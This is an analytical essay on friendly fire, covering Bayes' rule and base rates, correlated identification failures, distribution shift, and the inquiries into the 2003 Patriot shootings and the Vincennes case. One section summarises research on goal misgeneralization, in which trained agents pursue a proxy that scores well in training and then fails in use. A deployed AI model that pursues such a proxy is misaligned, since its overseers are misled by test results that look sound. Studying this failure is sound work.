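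Armed forces make that judgement in their rules of engagement. *Who Goes There* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment's study of friendly fire for the US Congress, compares two cases in its chapter *Avoiding Fratricide*. Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier in wartime assume an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show otherwise, because one attacker that gets through may disable the ship. Fighters defending a large area with several layers of defences assume an unknown aircraft may be friendly, because the next layer can still stop an attacker. Tank crews behave more like the carrier's defenders, because a crew that hesitates may be killed.

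The study also argues that rules can be too strict. As they tighten, losses to friendly fire fall but losses to the enemy rise, and at some point total losses start to rise. The study illustrates this with a sketched curve that isn't based on data, so the curve doesn't show where that point lies.

### Bayes' rule and the traffic over Iraq

A profile's false-positive rate is the share of friendly aircraft that match it. A commander needs to know the share of matches that are friendly, which also depends on how many friendly and enemy aircraft are flying. A commander who confuses the two may hear that a profile matches only one friendly aircraft in 10,000 and conclude that only one match in 10,000 will be friendly.

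Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use in odds:

odds that a match is an enemy = prior odds × (hit rate ÷ false-positive rate).

The prior odds are the number of enemies per friend before considering any sensor reading. If there are E enemies and F friends, the profile matches E × hit rate of the enemies and F × false-positive rate of the friends. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a match is an enemy, which equal the prior odds multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the false-positive rate.

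The calculation can use figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force studied how Patriot performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or single flights. That is a friendly-to-enemy ratio of about 4,556 to 1, which the board rounds to 4,000 to 1.

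Suppose the profile matches every enemy missile and, by mistake, one friendly sortie in 10,000. Both rates are assumptions, not measurements of Patriot. Among nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, we would expect nine correct matches and 4.1 false ones. About 31 per cent of matches would therefore be friendly aircraft, which puts the odds that a match is an enemy missile at about 2.2 to 1.

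If the same profile is applied to nine friendly sorties and nine missiles, the expected number of friendly matches drops to 0.0009, and about one match in 10,000 is a friend. A force would have to fight more than a thousand wars of this size to expect one false match.

The table repeats the sum for other error rates, again with perfect detection.

| Friendly sorties that match by mistake | Expected friendly matches in 41,000 sorties | Friends among all matches, Iraq 2003 mix | Friends among all matches, equal numbers |
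|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.5% | 0.0001% |

Even the worst profile in the table looks acceptable when friends and real targets are equally numerous. With the traffic over Iraq, however, keeping friends to at most 1% of matches would require an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties, which is very hard to establish by trial.

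Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A battery that never fired would have missed every missile but still classified more than 99.97 per cent of these objects correctly. That is slightly better than the 99.9 per cent for a battery that caught every missile but also matched one friendly sortie in 1,000.

The sensor must also be very discriminating, since a hit rate of 99 per cent with one false positive in 10,000 requires a d′ of about 6. If d′ is 2, both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the traffic is as it was in Iraq, the best threshold is so high that the weapon would match fewer than one missile in 1,000. Real readings may not follow bell curves that far from the middle, so these figures show only the scale of the problem. They help explain why designers rely on features as distinctive as a ballistic missile's steep descent.

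The 2003 figures were of the same order as those in the invented example. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, counts 11 engagements, two of which were shootings of friendly aircraft. That is 18 per cent of engagements, or one shooting per 20,500 sorties out of 41,000. These figures neither confirm nor refute the assumed rate. If the true expectation had been 4.1, chance alone would have produced two or fewer about 22 per cent of the time. The engagement count may also omit some matches, since crews may have held fire on objects that the computer labelled as missiles.

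The same problem arises in any search for something rare. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that if the watched population grows while the number of real targets stays fixed, the chance that a flagged person is a target falls towards zero. In the worked example, another 41,000 friendly flights over Iraq with no additional missiles would have raised the friendly share of matches from 31 to 48 per cent.

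The same problem affects software that detects intruders on computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, reports that most of these detectors still raised false alarms on about one harmless event in 100, more than twenty years after Stefan Axelsson explained why a rate that high makes them nearly useless. A network analyst can take the time to discard a false alarm, but a missile crew may have only seconds to do so.

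The choice of denominator matters after a war as well. In the Gulf War of 1991, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that some analysts prefer to compare those 35 with the 20,000 or more enemy dead, which makes the rate well under 1 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first rises whenever the enemy kills fewer Americans, even if friendly fire stays the same. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), analysts at Britain's defence laboratory, similarly note that friendly fire in Iraq in 2003 was statistically rare but stood out because losses to the enemy were so low.

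### One flight and many looks

Sorties are a crude count of the opportunities for a rare error, because a radar measures each aircraft repeatedly and several batteries may track it at once. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot fire units in Iraq and put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions", enough for very improbable failures to occur.

Suppose batteries looked at each sortie 100 times, for a total of 4.1 million looks. If each look had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about one sortie in 10,000 would be falsely matched, and the expected number of false matches would again be 4.1. At one in 10,000 per look, it would be about 410. An error rate therefore means little without its unit, which could be a look, a track, a flight or a day of operation.

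However, looks at the same aircraft are rarely independent. If one aircraft in 10,000 has a flight path that fits the missile profile throughout, and the rest never fit it, a hundred looks at any aircraft all produce the same result. The number of false matches then depends on the number of unusual flights, and extra looks don't change it. Most systems probably fall between this case and full independence.

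Counting sorties can also overstate the exposure. Many of the 41,000 flights may never have come near a Patriot battery, or may have passed one high and level, looking nothing like a missile. Some false matches involve no aircraft at all. One of the 2003 shootings began with a track of a missile that did not exist. Such errors depend on how long the radars run and what interferes with them, so counting flights will not predict them.

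### Checks that fail together

The usual remedy for a high false-positive rate is a second check. If one friendly flight in 100 resembles a missile and one in 100 fails to answer an IFF challenge, it is tempting to multiply the two and expect both failures on one flight in 10,000. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. The general rule is

chance that both checks fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed.

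Suppose the damage that disables a transponder also tends to make an aircraft return fast and by an unplanned route. If half the flights that fail the IFF check also resemble a missile, both checks fail on one flight in 200. Over 41,000 sorties, that produces 205 friendly matches instead of the 4.1 predicted by simple multiplication.

Repeating a single check runs into the same difficulty. Some IFF failures are momentary, as when a wing blocks the signal, and a second challenge a little later may succeed. A transponder that is dead for the whole flight fails at every challenge. Let s be the share of flights with a dead transponder, q the chance that a working one misses any given challenge, and k the number of challenges. If the momentary failures are independent, the share of friendly flights that never answer is

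s + (1 − s) × q^k.

If 0.5 per cent of friendly flights have a dead transponder (s) and each challenge to a working transponder has a 5 per cent chance of failing (q), a single challenge leaves 5.5 per cent of friendly flights unidentified. Three challenges leave 0.51 per cent and ten leave 0.50 per cent. The remaining flights have dead transponders, so further challenges won't identify them, even from a second battery.

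The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the IFF system of the time, "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. The board's public summary gives no failure rate and doesn't separate momentary failures from lasting ones, so it can't supply real values for the formula. The board wanted the system repaired and also recommended safe return corridors, routes on which air defences expect friendly aircraft. A corridor can protect an aircraft whose transponder has failed, provided the pilot can still navigate to it and the air defence battery has the right map.

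Claims about safeguards often overlook how much their effects overlap. In a hypothetical example in *Avoiding Fratricide*, one team says that better knowledge of where units are would prevent 75 per cent of friendly-fire incidents, and another says the same of better identification. Both can be right, since most incidents have several causes and removing any one might prevent them. But the two figures aren't enough to work out how many incidents would remain if a force adopted both measures. About 6 per cent would remain if the measures work independently, 25 per cent if they prevent the same incidents, and none if each prevents all the incidents the other misses.

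### Three ways conditions can shift

All these calculations assume that the rates from testing still hold in use. Distribution shift can break that assumption by changing any of three quantities for each type of object, such as a strike aircraft or a particular model of tank: how many are present, how often they match the profile, and what share belongs to the enemy. The expected number of enemy matches for each type is the product of these three quantities.

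A weapon can meet a different mix of objects from the one its way of operating suits, as Patriot did in Iraq. The board wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack. It was a poor match for nine missiles among 41,000 friendly sorties. Hawley traces the mismatch to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from that system. Few friendly objects fly at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works lower down, in much more crowded and ambiguous air. This account rests on one engineer's recollection, but it fits the board's finding.

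A change in the mix of aircraft can raise the false-positive rate as well as the number of friends, because the rate is an average over types. Suppose friendly transport aircraft match once in 100,000 flights and friendly strike aircraft once in 1,000. The average is about one in 9,200 with nine transports for every strike aircraft, and about one in 2,000 with equal numbers. A commander can recalculate the average for the expected traffic only if testers report a rate for each type.

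A type of object matches the target profile more or less often when its appearance changes. *Avoiding Fratricide* predicts that enemies will hide their weapons or alter their appearance, which lowers the hit rate. Weather, wear or new equipment may also make some friendly objects fit the profile. Recounting the traffic cannot correct for these changes, because the old match rates no longer describe the objects and new ones have to be measured. The mix of objects and their appearance often change together. For example, an anti-tank munition tuned on snow and fired over a town in August encounters more metal roofs than the test range had, and the sun has made them hotter.

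The link between an object's appearance and its status can also change while the object looks the same. During the Cold War, a Soviet-built tank in Europe belonged to the Warsaw Pact, so NATO could treat the model as a sign of the enemy. In the Gulf War, Syria fought on the American side with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France.

Suppose a seeker recognises one model of tank without error, in an area that holds 300 of them. If all 300 are Iraqi, it makes no false matches. If 100 belong to Syria, an ally, a third of its matches are friendly tanks. In Bayes' terms, a reading that shows only the model is equally likely from a friendly or an enemy tank of that model, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reading does not change the odds that the tank is an enemy's. The study suggests looking for other differences, such as engines, radio frequencies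 or the enemy's habits, but any of these could also become unreliable.

### A proxy that passes the test

"Soviet-built tank" had served as a proxy for "enemy tank", and in Cold War Europe the two would have agreed in nearly every realistic trial. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of this kind of failure in software agents that learn by trial and reward. Its example is a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns "go to the corner" does almost as well as one that learns "go to the cheese". When the cheese is moved, the first mouse still goes to the corner.

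The paper calls a situation non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. It calls a situation distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount, C. Distinguishing situations make up a share α of those in training and a larger share β of those in use. All the others are non-distinguishing.

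Training never finds a perfect policy, so suppose it accepts any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper proves that if α is no greater than ε, training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls short of the true goal by more than βC on average. Such a policy loses at most one point in each distinguishing situation, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within ε. If α and ε are both 0.1 per cent, β is 50 per cent and C is 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.001 on average in training and more than 0.4 in use.

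The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, not that training will produce one. It also concerns learning agents, while many target profiles are fixed rules that engineers wrote. Its point about averages still applies to any profile that testers judge by overall score. If only one object in 1,000 on a range is a friend that looks like an enemy, a profile that gets every such case wrong can still score 99.9 per cent.

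The paper proposes searching for the situations where the policy does worst compared with the best possible, instead of sampling typical ones. It proves that a policy within ε of the best result under that search stays within ε of the best score in any mixture of the situations the search covers. In simulated grid worlds, training methods based on this idea resisted the proxy better than random sampling did, though they sometimes failed too. For a weapon, this would mean searching for friendly and civilian objects that match the profile, however rare they are in ordinary traffic.

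The guarantee holds only for situations the search can reach, and only if someone scores them correctly. In a Cold War trial that marked every Soviet-built tank as an enemy, no search could have revealed that "Soviet-built" was only a proxy for "enemy", because the trial would have scored an attack on an ally's Soviet-built tank as correct.

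## Inquiries into the Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and an American fighter fired on a Patriot radar. The number of friendly flights made a few false matches likely, but it does not explain why these particular aircraft matched. British and American investigators agreed on much of what happened but less on the cause.

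### The loss of Tornado ZG710

ZG710, an RAF Tornado, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. It was the second aircraft of a pair. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry, the crew ran through their checks in Kuwaiti airspace, noted that the IFF switches were set correctly and began to descend. At 17,938 feet a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed both men, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

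The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. FlightGlobal reported in 2004 that they had successfully engaged one the day before and were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time of the shooting. When their system began tracking the Tornado, the symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

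Accounts differ on how much time the crew had. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts three minutes between the first classification and the aircraft's destruction, which would include the missile's flight. The RAF Board's figure of one minute is the best supported, because the Board had witness statements from both countries, whereas Hawley mentions the ten seconds in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles. The difference matters because the Board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

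### Criteria for the whole world's missiles

The first contributory factor the Board listed was Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. These were "very broad" because they reflected the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it started its descent. The Board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

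Nothing in the Board's findings suggests that the radar measured the flight path wrongly, so the error was in the specification. There was some reason for a broad profile, since an army that may deploy anywhere has an interest in identifying every type of anti-radiation missile. These missiles differ in how they fly, so a profile that covers them all has to include a wide range of speeds and angles. But a defender gains nothing by covering missiles that the enemy does not have, and each extra type may cause more aircraft to match the profile.

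The Board's reading seems better than calling this a distribution shift. A profile meant for an unknown enemy did end up in use beneath the approach to a busy friendly air base, but planners knew both the enemy and the air base before the war began, so they could have tightened the criteria in advance.

A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that Patriot's targeting was "so generic" that many coalition aircraft could meet its criteria. If so, other aircraft probably met them while descending, and only their IFF replies protected them. The other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF, according to The Cove, and it survived.

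### The missing reply

The Board concluded that ZG710's IFF had a fault. There was no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The shooting therefore involved an input error, the missing reply, as well as a profile that was too broad.

Several checks failed to reveal the fault. The ground crew tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. A British anti-aircraft unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported nothing wrong. The navigator checked the switches, but the set can fail to transmit even when they are in the right position. The Board thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation, and investigators found that some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for an aircraft whose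 IFF had failed, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the failure. The Board also found that the written instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

The second gap was at the battery, where the Mode 4 equipment worked but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. This was also an input error, since the battery lacked a reading that might have identified the aircraft. The Board judged that the missing codes made the accident more probable and counted them as a contributory factor. It is hard to judge how much more probable, because the RAF's ground check covered only Mode 4 and gave no assurance that ZG710's Mode 1 worked. If one power supply served both modes, its failure would have disabled both.

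The US Army already knew that its electronic identification was unreliable. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on a briefing in which the Army's lessons-learned centre wrote that too low a percentage of aircraft had been identified during exercises in the region, and that there were "too many points of failure". Earlier tests had also shown that challenges could overload transponders. With some 60 Patriot units in the war, repeated challenges could stop some transponders from replying, which weakens the case for challenging a silent aircraft again.

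### A battery on its own

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link to show them what other radars detected. The RAF Board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without a full connection to its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The Board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

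Missing communications and weak rules of engagement are faults in the safeguards around a target profile, not in the profile itself. The Board found that the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had labelled an anti-radiation missile. In practice, the label and the silence were sufficient grounds to shoot, so the breadth of the criteria directly affected the decision to fire.

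ZG710 had followed the published speeds and heights for its return. The Board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if those procedures had reflected the positions of the Patriot batteries and the reach of their missiles. This comes closer to distribution shift, because air planners sent friendly aircraft down towards a base within reach of a weapon whose target profile fitted some descending aircraft. Authority was also divided between an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which had tactical control of all air defences, and a land commander in Kuwait, who had operational command of the Army's batteries.

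The last of the main factors was training. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained and the Board describes them as fully trained, but both can be true. Their course taught them to recognise generic threats and covered little about Iraq's weapons or false alarms. It also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Patriot's software had therefore been designed, and its operators trained, for conditions unlike the traffic over Iraq, so the distribution shift affected both.

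### The F/A-18 and the false tracks

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley's later account, batteries stayed in that mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* from near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and believed it was the missile's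 target. The operators became "increasingly confident" because each report seemed to confirm the others. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

Hawley describes that order differently. The tactical director at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The director did not know, or did not remember in the moment, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

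The two accounts also differ on what the operators were looking at. Central Command found that they had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that the system had shown a ballistic missile where none existed, and that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed missile, and the seeker detected the F/A-18. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* offers some support for Hawley's account. It describes a report in which the Army's missile-defence command acknowledged that interference between the many electronic systems on the battlefield could have contributed.

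Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested a mechanism that would partly reconcile the two. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), he proposed that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals, and that their computers had then associated the resulting false targets with real aircraft nearby. He also argued that the interceptor should have searched only a limited area, and that it had to change course sharply to reach the jet. His explanation was an outsider's hypothesis, since the Army had published little of its evidence.

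The kind of fault depends on which account is right. If the track was false, the error was in the input. The readings were those of a ballistic missile, so even a perfect description of one would have matched. The interceptor then applied its own profile, and if Postol is right about the change of course, either that profile or the interceptor's search area was too permissive. If the radar tracked the F/A-18 correctly, the fault lay in the classification criteria or in how people read the display. The Washington Post noted that Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

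False tracks had appeared well before the war. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a Dallas television report, describes several weeks with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait whose screens repeatedly showed false missile symbols. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the television crew that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. A battery in Jordan had the same problem before the invasion, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a short information paper, also records that Patriot units in different countries had not shared what they knew about such anomalies.

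Riggs relied on unnamed Army sources for details of the shooting itself. They said the symbol was more convincing than any earlier false track, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. The crew could have called up data showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of another battery saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change from an unknown object to a missile. The officers there had more time, so they examined the flight data and held fire, although they had orders to launch.

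If this account is accurate, two batteries saw much the same false label, and the one with time to look at the speed did not shoot. This is the closest the episode comes to a controlled comparison. However, the account relies on one reporter's anonymous sources, and there may be no records to check it against. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The Defense Science Board also warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

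### A Patriot radar as the target

On 24 March, between the two shootings, a US Air Force F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. The missile damaged the battery's radar and injured nobody. Central Command first said that the radar had locked on to the jet, according to the news agency AP. Government Executive reports that the Patriot's crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that the system had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy.

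The pilot mistook the radar for an Iraqi one. The lock did not show whose radar it was, and the missile homed in on it anyway. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, defended the pilot's decision in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

Patriot's earlier errors may have made pilots more willing to fire. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, which reports that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. One F-16 pilot complained that Patriot crews were regularly locking on to them, and was unapologetic about the loss of one of the crews' radars. The Air Force maintained that the pilot who fired had not known the radar was American.

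### Trust in the system

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the air-defence branch had reached the point where the shootings could happen. He acted because two of 11 engagements had been fratricides, and he did not want another reconstruction of the shootings. He also complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent much of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

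That count may be too low. Battle logs quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) record that a battery "auto engaged a spurious track" about 12 hours before the Tornado's loss, and that the missile launched before the crew could override the system. Hawley's 11 engagements were against nine Iraqi missiles and two aircraft, so they do not include this shot. If it is added, Patriot fired at the wrong target in three of 12 engagements.

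Hawley traces the errors to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated most of the work and left operators with whatever the computer could not handle, without establishing whether people could do that job. The Army also assumed, without testing it, that operators would catch the computer's mistakes. A series of operational tests showed that the software misclassified tracks, but later versions did not fully correct the problem, and the test results did not reach training or tactics.

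Patriot's reputation from the Gulf War of 1991 made the Army even more confident in it. President George H. W. Bush had announced that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, a congressional panel concluded the following year that the true number was no more than four out of 47. Hawley reports that crews nevertheless learned to trust the system "without question", and that their training consisted largely of drills. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to the Army briefing described by Government Executive, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had deteriorated.

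Hawley was not a neutral observer, because he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. The 2004 assessment also drew on the inquiries it seems to confirm, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But his warning came before the shootings, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted what happened.

Over-trust explains the shooting of the Tornado better than that of the F/A-18. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a label and a missing reply, and had been trained to believe both. The soldiers whom Riggs watched had seen many false missiles and often distrusted the screen. One wondered whether even the first Iraqi missile that Patriot shot down was real. The day after White's death, the same battery saw 15 supposed ballistic missiles at once and did not fire. Its crew had doubts but lacked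 a quick way to act on them, and on 2 April the automatic mode left them no time.

### Who could have narrowed the criteria

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, applied a method from safety engineering to the loss of the Tornado. Nancy Leveson, McCarthy's supervisor at MIT, had developed the method for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst examines each level of command to work out what it should have controlled, what the people there believed, and why their decisions made sense to them, rather than looking for the first broken part. McCarthy relied on the British summary and the Defense Science Board's public report, so the thesis contains little new evidence, but it shows who could have intervened.

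The broad criteria are the clearest case. The people who set them for worldwide use made the specification error, and nobody closer to the war corrected it. The battalion headquarters never told the battery to narrow the criteria. The missing data link was only a partial excuse, because the radio relay worked and the crew could have entered tighter settings by hand. Higher commands had no policy strict enough to ensure that the criteria were fitted to the threats expected in Iraq.

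The U.S. Army's information paper suggests one reason. It reports that one of the Army's problems was "minimal" general knowledge of Patriot's preset data and how they affect the air battle. People who do not know what a target profile contains are unlikely to notice that it is too broad.

McCarthy also asks why nobody reported that ZG710 was not responding to IFF during an entire mission, when controllers normally challenge aircraft entering their airspace. He recommends IFF checks at several points in each flight, using codes from an independent source. Without an independent source, the ground crew may load the wrong codes into an aircraft, test it against the same codes and find no fault.

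The method finds inadequate control at every level but gives little guidance on which failure mattered most. Knowing which aircraft the battery shot down also makes it easier to list what a headquarters might have ordered. McCarthy does recognise that the battery's isolation was deliberate. Commanders let it operate without its equipment because nearby troops needed protection from missiles, and holding it back would also have been risky.

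### Criteria, transponder, crew or organisation

Central Command gave a much narrower explanation of the Tornado's loss than the RAF did. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command found that Patriot misidentified the aircraft because the aircraft's IFF had failed. It also found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules, and it found no negligence. The RAF Board agreed that the IFF had failed and that the crew had followed the rules, but it treated the IFF fault as one of eight contributory factors.

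Both accounts can be right about the facts. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft, and tighter criteria or a short delay might well have saved it too. Choosing one of these as the cause means taking the others for granted. Central Command in effect took the criteria for granted and treated the aircraft's silence as the abnormality. That is hard to defend, because exercises had already shown that friendly aircraft often failed to answer, and the profile's designers and users should have allowed for it.

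The IFF explanation also explains little about the loss of the F/A-18. Central Command's published summary, as the Washington Post describes it, did not attribute that loss to a transponder, and a track that matches no real object cannot send a reply. The broad anti-radiation criteria do not explain it either, because the system had classed the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In both losses, the system assigned a wrong label that the crew had little time or help to check, and testers had already seen the system misclassify tracks.

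Hawley's organisational explanation therefore covers more of the evidence than the others, but it is the least specific. It explains why errors of this kind were likely, but not why they involved these aircraft on these nights. Hawley concedes that researchers in the field are good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur but poor at predicting their number and timing.

The institutions involved had reasons to prefer some explanations to others. A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, emphasised problems that went beyond Patriot, such as combat identification. The RAF Board's criticism of Patriot is more credible because the Board also faulted the Tornado's IFF, the routing of aircraft and the instructions to aircrew.

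Investigators also disagreed about individual blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it found there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

### What changed afterwards

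The quickest change came after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing at anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft but did not improve the system's ability to recognise them, and it raised the risk of missing a real attack. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley judged that the order had in effect taken Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. According to Trench Art, commanders also barred crews from using the fully automatic modes and told pilots to rely on unencrypted IFF, which worked better.

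In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a controller challenge every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would fit all its Tornado GR4s with new IFF equipment by mid-2007.

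The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command centres, revised tactics, and software that was better at classifying objects and matching tracks from different radars. It does not specify whether the Army had narrowed the anti-radiation criteria, whose breadth was the RAF Board's main complaint about the target profile.

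A later software package, meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq, went through an operational test in 2006. The Army also tried out a larger command post that would take over firing decisions from the two people in a van. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews in the test had not reached the required standard, so the result does not show how much was due to bad software and how much to poor preparation. Army evaluators nevertheless concluded that the new version required more of operators than the Army's training prepared them for. The request to release it to units mostly did not address those problems.

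The Cove's article uses the ZG710 case to advise Australian crews on a new air-defence system. It recommends fitting the classification criteria as closely as possible to the known threat and revising them as the threat changes. Similar mistakes have continued, however. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes a much later case in which the US Navy mistook its own jet for an incoming missile.

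By 2017 the US Army had added incidents like those in Iraq to its Patriot courses and was teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that the courses had not become much longer, and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Tests of new software continued to produce the same kinds of error, particularly when crews met unscripted situations they had not been trained for.

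## Inquiries into aircraft mistaken for attackers

In the Patriot shootings of 2003, a computer labelled friendly aircraft as missiles before anyone fired. Computers had a smaller part in three other shootings, in which a person decided that the aircraft was an attacker. An American cruiser destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, an Iranian battery destroyed a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, and another American cruiser shot down a US Navy jet in 2024.

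### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. About seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which produced the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

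Fogarty's team had unusually good evidence. The ship's Aegis system, which combines a long-range radar with computers that track many aircraft at once, recorded the airliner's height, speed, course and IFF replies throughout the flight. The recordings contradict much of what the crew reported or later remembered.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent in the last minute; several people remembered about 7,800 feet |
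| Speed | A gradual rise to about 385 knots | 445 knots in the ship's report afterwards |
| IFF | Mode 3, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode 2, a military mode, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside the airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from its centre line | Away from the airliners' usual line and turning to attack |

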